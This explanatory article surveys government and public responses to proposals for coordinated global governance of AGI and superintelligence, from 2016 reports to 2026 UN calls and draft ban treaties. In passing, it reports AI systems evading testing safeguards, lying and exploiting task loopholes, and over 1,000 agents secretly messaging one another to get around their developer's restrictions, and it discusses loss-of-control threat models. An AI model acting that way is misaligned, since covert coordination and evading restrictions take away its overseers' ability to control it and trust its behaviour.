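# How governments and publics have received the idea of a coordinated global response to artificial general intelligence

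## What the policy target is, and what a coordinated response could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match people across most or all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence would far exceed people in nearly all of them. Some researchers, campaigners and heads of AI companies ask governments to treat AGI, or the superintelligence that might follow it, as a danger to manage together. This request reached the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026. On the 21st, leaders from 20 countries called for international oversight of advanced AI. The next day, President Donald Trump told the assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control the technology.

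A government that says it takes AGI seriously may mean that it accepts one or more of four claims: that AGI is possible, that it is near, that it is dangerous, and that it calls for joint action by states. Politicians and reporters often treat these as a single claim, but a government can accept some of them and reject the others.

### Four separate claims

In his speech, Trump described AI as enormously powerful but scorned the idea that it might be catastrophic. He told the assembly that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to Khaama Press, in *Trump Says US Will Officially Rename AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*. He also likened people who warn that AI will kill everyone to people who warn about climate change, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump renames AI ‘super intelligence’ as leaders jostle over dangers*. He conceded that the technology "brings challenges", but he rejects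 joint control of it. His view of AI's power falls short of a belief in AGI, since a technology can transform an economy without matching people at most intellectual work.

The leaders who called for oversight a day earlier took nearly the opposite position. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) with the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), from Stubb's office. The opening lines base the case on present systems, citing the rapid development of the most capable models and recent incidents in which such models got around testing safeguards. Neither the danger described nor the call for joint action depends on AGI being possible, let alone near, so a leader who thinks AGI is a fantasy could agree with all of it.

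How soon a government expects AGI mostly affects when it acts. A government that believes AGI is possible but forty years away has a reason to fund research but hardly any reason to negotiate this year. Official statements can also leave out the question of timing. Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, describes current systems as the beginning of "a new era of Super Intelligence". The order does not forecast when AGI will arrive or mention AGI at all.

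Governments most visibly refuse the step from recognising danger to acting jointly. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a regular US–China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a channel for reporting incidents. But Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, insisted that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). This position is consistent with fearing AI, because a state that fears a technology may decide that the safest course is to build it first or to regulate it at home. The case for joint action needs a further premise, that one state's restraint would leave it exposed to systems built elsewhere.

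States can also coordinate to develop AI rather than restrain it. At the same General Assembly, French President Emmanuel Macron proposed that countries pool their investment to build an advanced open-source model, so that none of them would become the "vassal" of a great power.

### What the terms cover

There is no agreed definition of AGI. *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*, in Business Today, gives a common popular one, in which AGI is "human-equivalent AI", the stage between today's single-task systems and superintelligence. This scheme fits the present badly, because current models already write software, hold conversations and carry out errands across the internet. "Human-equivalent" also doesn't specify which people, at which tasks, or how many mistakes are allowed. Some critics doubt that any wording could be precise enough for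 a law.

Superintelligence has a somewhat clearer meaning within the field, if only because it sets such a high bar. *'Artificial' or 'super'?*, an article in The Week, cites USA Today, which says the industry uses the word for a system "smarter and more capable than humans across every imaginable skillset". It also cites Defense One, which says the term refers to future systems.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model at the frontier this year will probably be an ordinary one in two years. The distinction between frontier AI and superintelligence matters to lawmakers because a rule about frontier AI applies to companies and products that exist now, whereas a rule about superintelligence, in the field's sense, would not yet apply to anything on sale. Governments have not settled even what counts as frontier AI. Before the first US–China talks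 on AI under the Trump administration, Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms such as "what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner, in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human direction and people cannot regain control. Software agents that break out of a test do not meet this definition if engineers shut them down an hour later. Officials who speak of "human control" may mean something different, that a commander should not hand a decision to a machine. A commander who does so has made a choice, whereas people who lose control of a system have not, and they may be unable to regain it.

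### The American renaming of AI

Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. Trump announced the change in his UN speech, saying the word "artificial" undersold the technology, and he hoped other countries would follow. A week later he signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order directing federal departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

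The order's third section gives "super intelligence" the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence". Mondaq explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* that the existing statute defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. A program that suggests films would seem to qualify, so the order would call it "super intelligence" even though it has none of the abilities that researchers mean by the word.

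The legal meaning could still change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new federal definition. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that only Congress can alter the statute, and that the order places no obligations on private parties. Trump has gone further than the order. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considers anyone who keeps the old term "THE ENEMY". The Straits Times reported in *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) that he later said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory, though neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details.

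As a result, the phrase "super intelligence" in an American document is not evidence of a view about AGI. The US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" covers AI in general and need not concern superintelligence. When the two governments first agreed to hold talks in May 2026, the Chinese state news agency reported the agreement under the title *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026).

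Both senses already appear in news coverage, sometimes in the same article. In one from November 2026, VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, explains "SI" as what is commonly known as AI, reports Trump's opposition to any global regulation of "superintelligence", and quotes a member of Congress who wants to ban "artificial superintelligence". Trump was objecting to controls on the whole technology, while the congresswoman wanted to ban only AI that would surpass people. A reader who took both statements in the same sense would think the two politicians disagreed about one proposal, when they were talking about different ones.

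### Six levels of commitment

Like "super intelligence", "coordination" can mean many things, from a sentence in a communiqué to a worldwide ban. It helps to separate six levels, from weakest to strongest.

The weakest form of coordination is a shared statement, in which leaders endorse a principle without committing to anything further. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. The Standard noted in *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* that little further cooperation had followed by May 2026. Such understandings can also be unwritten. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA observed that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Both understandings concern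 what commanders may delegate, and a government could accept them without having any opinion on AGI.

The second level is dialogue and incident notice, in which states commit to keep talking and to warn each other when something goes wrong. The US–China channel is an example, although the White House has not said what would count as an incident. The third level is joint scientific assessment, in which a common body reports on what the systems can do and how they fail. The UN created an independent scientific panel on AI in 2025. Such a panel can narrow disagreement over the facts, but each government remains free to decide how to respond to them.

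The fourth level is common testing standards, with which states begin to shape what developers do. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "single set of global principles and standards". He will have to deal with the US government, which, according to Stan, has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

The fifth level is verified limits. States agree on things that developers may not do, or may do only under certain conditions, and they accept verification, which lets each state check that the others are keeping the agreement. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an article in The Indian Express by a defence and technology adviser, sketches parts of such a system. Any model trained with more than an agreed amount of computation would have to pass independent tests before release. Developers would have to give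 notice of large training runs, report serious incidents to a shared international registry within a fixed period, and show that they could suspend a system that behaved dangerously. The proposal relies on the need for advanced chips in such runs, which he regards as the industry's main physical choke point. He presents these duties as a way to let outsiders see what is happening at the frontier of AI development, and says that none of them would halt research.

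Prohibition is the strongest level of response. Yassamin Ansari, the Democratic representative quoted by VOA, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Her demand concerns American law. An international version would need other states to enact the same ban and let outsiders check compliance. Without those checks, it would be about as effective as a shared statement.

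States do not move up these levels automatically. The Indian Express column gives the example of cyberattacks. A UN group of government experts first met on the issue in 2004 and by 2015 had written 11 norms of responsible conduct, which the General Assembly endorsed. Two decades of meetings produced agreement on principles and a permanent forum for discussing them, but the norms are still voluntary and attacks on critical infrastructure continue.

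The Finnish–Norwegian call shows that "support" can cover very different commitments. Its signatories want common standards, which belong to the fourth level, and shared reports of serious safety incidents, which belong to the second. According to the Albanian-language outlet Mesazhi, in *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*, they also want UN members to consider an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI passes certain thresholds of capability. That institution could operate at the fifth level, but agreeing to consider it is a much weaker commitment than agreeing to obey it.

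News reports of the call differed accordingly. The Straits Times described a demand for "binding safety measures". Drawing on Politico, the South Korean broadcaster SBS reported in *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져* that the leaders wanted mandatory tests before companies release their models and did not ask anyone to slow or stop development. Both accounts can be right if the binding measures apply to companies. Stubb would like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but told Politico that the options should stay open.

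The United States and China did not sign, and neither, at the launch, did India, Japan, South Korea, Britain or France. Not all of those absences meant opposition to coordination. Britain was preparing its own plan for common standards, and France had called a UN Security Council meeting on AI. Signing did not amount to consent to inspection either, so "support for coordination" means little unless the level of coordination is specified.

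### Four positions

People take four main positions on what governments should do. Supporters of a ban want states to prohibit superintelligence by treaty, because they think no country could build it safely and none would hold back alone. Supporters of national leadership want their own country to reach the most powerful AI first and to stay free of outside control. An American executive order in the Federal Register (2026) calls this aim "our global AI dominance". A third group thinks governments should stop treating AGI as the target, because the term is too vague to regulate and draws attention away from the systems people already use. Advocates of limited steps want rival powers to keep communicating and work together on particular dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, while they continue to compete. These advocates include Brookings, in *How the US and China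 can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, and Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing.

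## How official attitudes changed, 2016 to early 2026

In October 2016, almost ten years before the leaders' call of September 2026, President Barack Obama's White House released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The council described AGI as a "notional future AI system" that would appear at least as intelligent as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It agreed with private-sector experts that AGI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

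### A distant possibility, 2016 to 2018

The council did not dismiss the fears as absurd, but it reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not they were justified. It said officials should address the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, because learning to handle these would prepare them for larger risks. They should also fund research into longer-term problems.

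That argument works best if AGI is far away. An agreement between states to limit dangerous systems could take years to negotiate and would be wasted effort if the fears were groundless, so a government that expected AGI within ten years would have had to decide whether to start negotiating before it knew if the fears were justified. The council's evidence on timing was less settled than its conclusion. It cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, then 24 years away, and it noted that expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries ahead. It also had reason to discount such forecasts, since a review of 95 predictions made from 1950 to 2012 had found that most expected general AI within 20 years.

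The council therefore recommended that a subcommittee track milestones that might show AGI was near and report on them to senior officials. Researchers suggested, for example, a robot that could do the full range of housework as well as a person. The council also recommended that the government follow progress abroad and ask companies to say when a milestone was near. None of this required an agreement with another state. The council did favour international dialogue on AI, but mainly to advance research and address shared problems. It also foresaw that competition might make laboratories more secretive, which would make their progress harder to follow.

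The people the White House consulted had similar priorities. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, reported that many speakers at two White House conferences put short-term concerns ahead of AGI. But Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, argued in the Space Science and Engineering Center's *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that officials had underestimated the technology and so made weak recommendations on transparency.

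In April 2018, after hearing 57 witnesses, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence reached much the same view as the White House. In *AI in the UK* (2018), the committee wrote that it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real opportunities and risks to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". It saw "little to no progress" towards AGI, citing the written evidence of one computer scientist, Michael Wooldridge.

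The peers nonetheless wanted a global summit to establish international norms for the design, development, regulation and deployment of AI. Their low opinion of AGI did not weaken their support for coordination, because they wanted it for AI that already existed. When Britain held a summit five years later, extreme risks were at the top of the agenda.

### Britain names the risk in 2021

The British government went further than the peers had. In its *National AI Strategy* (September 2021), it conceded that AGI might seem like science fiction but took the "firm stance" that government must take the possibility seriously and steer the technology in a peaceful direction that fits human aims. It also said that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. The strategy was one of the earliest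 official texts to name that risk.

The government's practical commitments were modest. The Office for AI, a policy team inside government, would coordinate departments' assessment of long-term risks, and the government would monitor progress more closely. Central government would work with the national security agencies to consider both narrow and more general AI "as a top-level security issue". Ministers also planned to help shape international norms and technical standards for AI in general. They gave priority to the effects of existing systems and expected AI to change society long before any system "wakes up".

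Like the American programme of 2016, this one combines work on present risks with monitoring of future ones. Britain's statements about AGI had changed much more than its plans for dealing with it.

### How the warnings reached ministers in 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, politicians could try a general-purpose system for themselves. The chair of a House of Commons committee opened an inquiry into AI by reading out questions that ChatGPT had written within two seconds.

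In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes the letter as widely read and notes that leading academics and executives signed it. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

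Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to give the danger of human extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Unlike the pause letter, the statement did not ask anyone to do anything specific, so the head of a company could sign it and carry on building AI. Ministers could no longer see the fear of extinction as confined to outsiders, but the statement gave them no policy to adopt or reject.

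Company heads also spoke to governments directly. On 4 May, Vice-President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. On 24 May, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and his office listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. When the one-sentence statement appeared six days later, Sunak assured the public that his government was looking at the matter carefully.

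He then brought in people who took the warnings seriously. In June he appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead a new government taskforce on advanced models. Two months earlier Hogarth had warned in the Financial Times of a race towards "God-like AI". Matt Clifford, another investor, helped prepare an international summit. Outside government, the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, published *A New National Purpose*, which called for a national laboratory to work with companies and other countries on safe AI, and for a United Nations framework on urgent safeguards.

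The order of these events suggests that the warnings influenced Sunak, though he also had other motives for acting on them. The Tony Blair Institute presented its plan as a way to put Britain at the forefront of global thinking on AI, and a summit could do the same.

Governments also reworded the warning when they took it up. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is about frontier AI and does not mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction. The governments saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They described the danger of losing control as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

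British officials explained this choice in a paper on how AI might develop by 2030. They argued that a model's risks come from what it can do and how people use it, regardless of how wide a range of tasks it can do as well as a person. They concluded that frontier models could be "risky without being an AGI". A government could endorse the declaration without expecting AGI, as with the Finnish–Norwegian call of 2026.

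### Four summits compared

Bletchley was the first of four summits, and Britain, as chair, called the summit's declaration a "landmark agreement" in the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* that the United States and China both supported it. Sunak's claim was narrower than some of the headlines. According to the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade, he said that the leading AI powers had agreed on "the urgency behind understanding the risks of AI". They had agreed to build shared evidence and support a network of safety research, while each state remained free to write its own rules.

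| Summit | Who signed | Who refused | Catastrophic risk or loss of control | Level of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China; New Zealand joined in 2024 | None of the countries represented | Possible "catastrophic" harm and "issues of control" | Shared statement, with a start on joint scientific assessment |
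| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU | China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement | Severe risks, including systems that evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission | Shared statement and joint scientific assessment, with early work towards common testing |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, India and the EU | The United States and Britain | No mention of either; a short passage on trust and safety | Shared statement |
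| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations, including the United States and China | None of the leading AI powers | No mention of either; a call for secure and trustworthy AI | Shared statement, with voluntary projects |

The ministers in Seoul gave the most specific account of loss of control, describing systems that might deceive people, get around safeguards or reproduce themselves without approval. They also agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, separately promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But the companies would set those thresholds themselves, and no government committed to enforcing them.

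Later declarations had many more signatories and much less text about extreme danger, partly because the hosts chose the agendas. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit". France and India wanted to discuss investment, access to the technology and its use in poorer countries, which attracted governments with little interest in frontier models. The change in wording is therefore a poor measure of how much any one government's beliefs had changed.

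Scientific cooperation continued while the declarations changed. The Bletchley governments had commissioned a joint report on the safety of advanced AI, with Bengio as chair. Its second edition came out on 3 February 2026. That day, according to the Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence*, a peer told the House of Lords that 100 experts from 30 countries had guided the report and had found that general-purpose AI was improving faster than expected. By then, the United Nations had created its own scientific panel.

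### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

The two governments gave almost opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance made the American case in a speech to the summit, saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies, and cautioned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian states. Most of this was an argument against regulation in general, since the Paris text was not binding.

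The British government said that it agreed with much of the statement but had declined to sign because it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. Some observers suspected that Britain wanted to avoid a quarrel with Trump, who had returned to office three weeks earlier. Asked about this, a spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, claimed not to know America's reasons for not signing.

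A few days later Britain changed the name of its AI Safety Institute, which had grown out of Hogarth's taskforce, to the AI Security Institute. The new name fits the explanation ministers had given in Paris. It also dropped "safety", a word the new American administration disliked, so the change does not show which motive counted for more.

The United States signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but it had not returned to its 2023 position. At the same summit, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance of AI outright. Signing did not contradict this, because the declaration offered only voluntary projects.

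### Rivalry, elections or doubt

New governments and growing economic rivalry could explain the move away from safety after 2023, as could growing doubt among officials that the danger was real. The dates and documents support the first explanation more strongly, though how much elections and rivalry mattered varied by country.

The election was decisive in the United States, where policy reversed too quickly for any new discovery about AI to explain the change. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day in office in January 2025, and Vance spoke in Paris three weeks later.

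A change of government explains much less in Britain. The Conservative government had imposed no binding rules on the companies that develop the most powerful models, and Labour promised such rules before winning the election of July 2024. But pressure against stricter policy had begun before the election. In February 2024 another Lords committee, on communications and digital affairs, complained that the government was focusing too much on a narrow view of AI safety and might miss "the AI goldrush", according to Professional Paraplanner's *House of Lords calls for a more 'positive vision' on AI* (2024). The peers feared that Britain would fall behind its competitors and depend on foreign firms for a critical technology.

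Labour ministers soon made a similar case. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), their response to a set of proposals for the industry, they described AI as potentially the "single biggest lever" for their main goals, above all economic growth. When the government reviewed the plan a year later, it stressed skills, public services and long-term growth, and it had still not introduced the promised bill on powerful models. Both main British parties had come to treat AI chiefly as an economic opportunity.

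In France, the emphasis shifted under the same president, so an election cannot explain the change. Emmanuel Macron's government had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but when he hosted the Paris summit 15 months later, he used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Competition with American and Chinese companies can explain this new emphasis.

British ministers had not retreated from their 2021 language about the danger of advanced AI by December 2025, two months after campaigners published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. When a peer asked about the risks from superintelligent AI, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that there was considerable uncertainty about AGI and superintelligence, but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*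 (2025). A minister risks little by giving such a reply, so it is better evidence that the official position had not changed than that ministers were worried.

Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records a Lords exchange on 26 January 2026, in which what appears to be the government's reply describes both the definition and the feasibility of superintelligence as still debated. Experts had given politicians grounds for this caution. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a UK Parliament committee that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were not on the direct path to superintelligence, though he considered them "a piece of the puzzle". He said that they could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, and that many research groups were working on their shortcomings. His evidence is a reason to be uncertain about how and when superintelligence might arrive,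 but not to dismiss the risk.

Some politicians combined doubts about AGI with concern about competition. On 3 February 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Ranger told the Lords that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He then described a "global battle" that British AI companies were fighting "right here, right now", and asked what ministers were doing to help them win government business. A politician who reasons this way can leave AGI off the agenda without thinking it impossible, because competition seems more urgent.

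Doubt was more open in Washington. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomer narratives" of a rapid leap to AGI had been wrong. He may have believed this all along, but he wrote it seven months after Trump revoked the Biden order, so he could equally have been defending a policy already chosen.

British ministers mostly treated uncertainty as a reason to wait. In the 3 February exchange, a peer asked the government to convene a commission or working group of experts to investigate the potential impact of faster progress towards superintelligent AI. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that the government was already taking a "proactive, evidence-led approach" and pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute.

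## The case for an international ban on superintelligence

Campaigners for a ban think waiting for better evidence about superintelligence is dangerous, because proof that people cannot control it might come only after someone has built it. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, made this argument in a June 2026 essay for the online magazine Persuasion. In September he published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) in TIME, urging governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

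The demand for a ban gained wide notice in October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls in one sentence for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the work. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including former US national security adviser Susan Rice, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The statement does not mention a treaty, inspectors or a way to recognise superintelligence in advance.

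Researchers had already begun to work on those details. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much fuller draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

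### The argument and the objections to it

The case for a ban begins with what AI companies say they want to build. Miotti quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has called his firm "a superintelligence research company". A stated aim is poor evidence that a company can achieve it, and sceptics doubt that present methods lead to AGI at all. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will acquire dangerous abilities, so governments should set limits early. They want development to stop before AGI, because a system that could automate AI research might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. This addresses doubts about timing, but if superintelligence is impossible, the limits would sacrifice useful systems for much less benefit.

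Advocates also argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. An automated process shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers or edit them by hand. Miotti cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that researchers understand perhaps 3 percent of what happens inside AI models. Developers have also failed to stop current models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Scher and colleagues infer that developers are not on course to solve the harder problem of controlling a system more capable than themselves.

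Recent incidents seem to support this inference. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, cites the discovery in July 2026 that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had exchanged secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. This is good evidence of weak control, but only over present systems. According to Common Dreams, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, considers the risk from present models low but puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

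Critics reply that alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the aims people intend, might succeed after a short pause, particularly if AI systems do much of the work. Scher and colleagues object to this plan because the first AGI systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to rely on. Their objection is a good reason to doubt the plan, but it does not show that the plan would fail.

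Some advocates of a ban rely heavily on the size of the risk. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, since the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Those figures are opinions about a technology that does not exist, whereas nuclear regulators can draw on decades of operating experience. A government that put the risk at one in 10,000 would need a different reason to support a ban.

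The third premise is that the harm would cross every border. Miotti expects superintelligence to be able to overpower the security forces of any country, including the one that built it, and concludes that no country has an interest in anyone developing it. Scher and colleagues argue that building defences, as societies do against most dangerous technologies, may not be enough, because some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may remain far cheaper than any defence. Even where defenders would eventually prevail, attackers could strike first, for instance before operators had secured the computer systems that run power grids.

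Miotti's claim about shared interests depends on his claim about control. If the builder could control a superintelligence, it would mainly endanger the builder's rivals, and a state that expected to build one would have a strong reason to continue. Scher and colleagues accept that a superintelligence that followed its owner's wishes might give that owner unrivalled economic or military power. They consider this another danger, but a government that trusts itself with such power might disagree.

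Advocates also argue that no company or state can safely stop alone. Some company heads have said the same about their industry. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would pause too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, also from Sanders's office. Amodei made a similar offer in February. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China might gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

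Opponents of a pause use the same facts to argue that the United States would lose its lead. Treaty advocates concede this, so they want rivals to stop at the same time. The strength of their answer depends on how likely both sides are to sign an agreement that they could verify.

The advocates conclude from these premises that states should jointly prohibit superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that a ban is rarely the best way to deal with a dangerous technology. They reject licensing for superintelligence because a regulator would know no better than the companies how to make it safe. They also reject waiting to stop later, because once a dangerous system exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones. They add that even a government that does not fear extinction could support a halt, since it would also slow mass unemployment and the misuse of AI.

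### How the ban would work

The institute's draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one can safely test for that ability, so the draft limits the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
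| From 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developers submit their code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, except for specific uses that the treaty body considers safe |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Prohibited |

The prohibition would apply to training runs smaller than those used for some existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. People could keep using such models but could not retrain them extensively. The treaty body could make exceptions for medical technology or self-driving cars.

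Inspectors would enforce these limits mainly by tracking chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such groups. A developer with a small hidden cluster would make slow progress, because 16 H100s need roughly a week to perform 10²² operations and would need almost two years to reach the prohibited level.

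Better training methods would weaken this safeguard. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in just over four years, and a training run small enough to escape monitoring could then produce a model as capable as one trained at the proposed limit today. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable. The researchers think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, and they propose checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. This seems the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because a small team can develop a better algorithm without a building or power supply that would reveal the work.

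Large data centres are much easier to find. Miotti points out that they use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to map the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Miotti also notes that the supply chain is narrow, because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But he expects better algorithms and smaller chips to make monitoring impossible, perhaps within a few years, so he wants governments to act soon.

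Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100 chips. Below that size, the treaty would rely on each government to search its own territory while international inspectors watched, so the other parties would depend partly on the government they were checking.

The United States and China would form the council that governs the treaty, and each could veto its decisions. If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then take stronger action to disrupt the work, which might include disabling chips. The institute's version would also impose export controls on countries outside the treaty and allow members to stop them from building superintelligence, even though they had never accepted the ban. This goes further than Miotti, who suggests export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation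 against outsiders.

The halt might last for decades. The draft doesn't set an exact test for ending it, but possible conditions include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a single development project under global monitoring. Because the council would act by consensus, either the United States or China alone could presumably keep the ban in force.

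Critics fear that a system for tracking chips and watching researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that states could abuse it, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow legal powers and shared international control as safeguards. They also admit that the treaty would give up some benefits of AI, expose sensitive information to inspectors and hurt financial markets. As of mid-2025, they saw too little concern in Washington or Beijing for either to agree, so they propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

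### Nuclear weapons, biological weapons and human cloning

Many of the draft's mechanisms come from arms control. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty. Scher and colleagues caution that such precedents show these measures are politically possible but do not guarantee they would work for AI.

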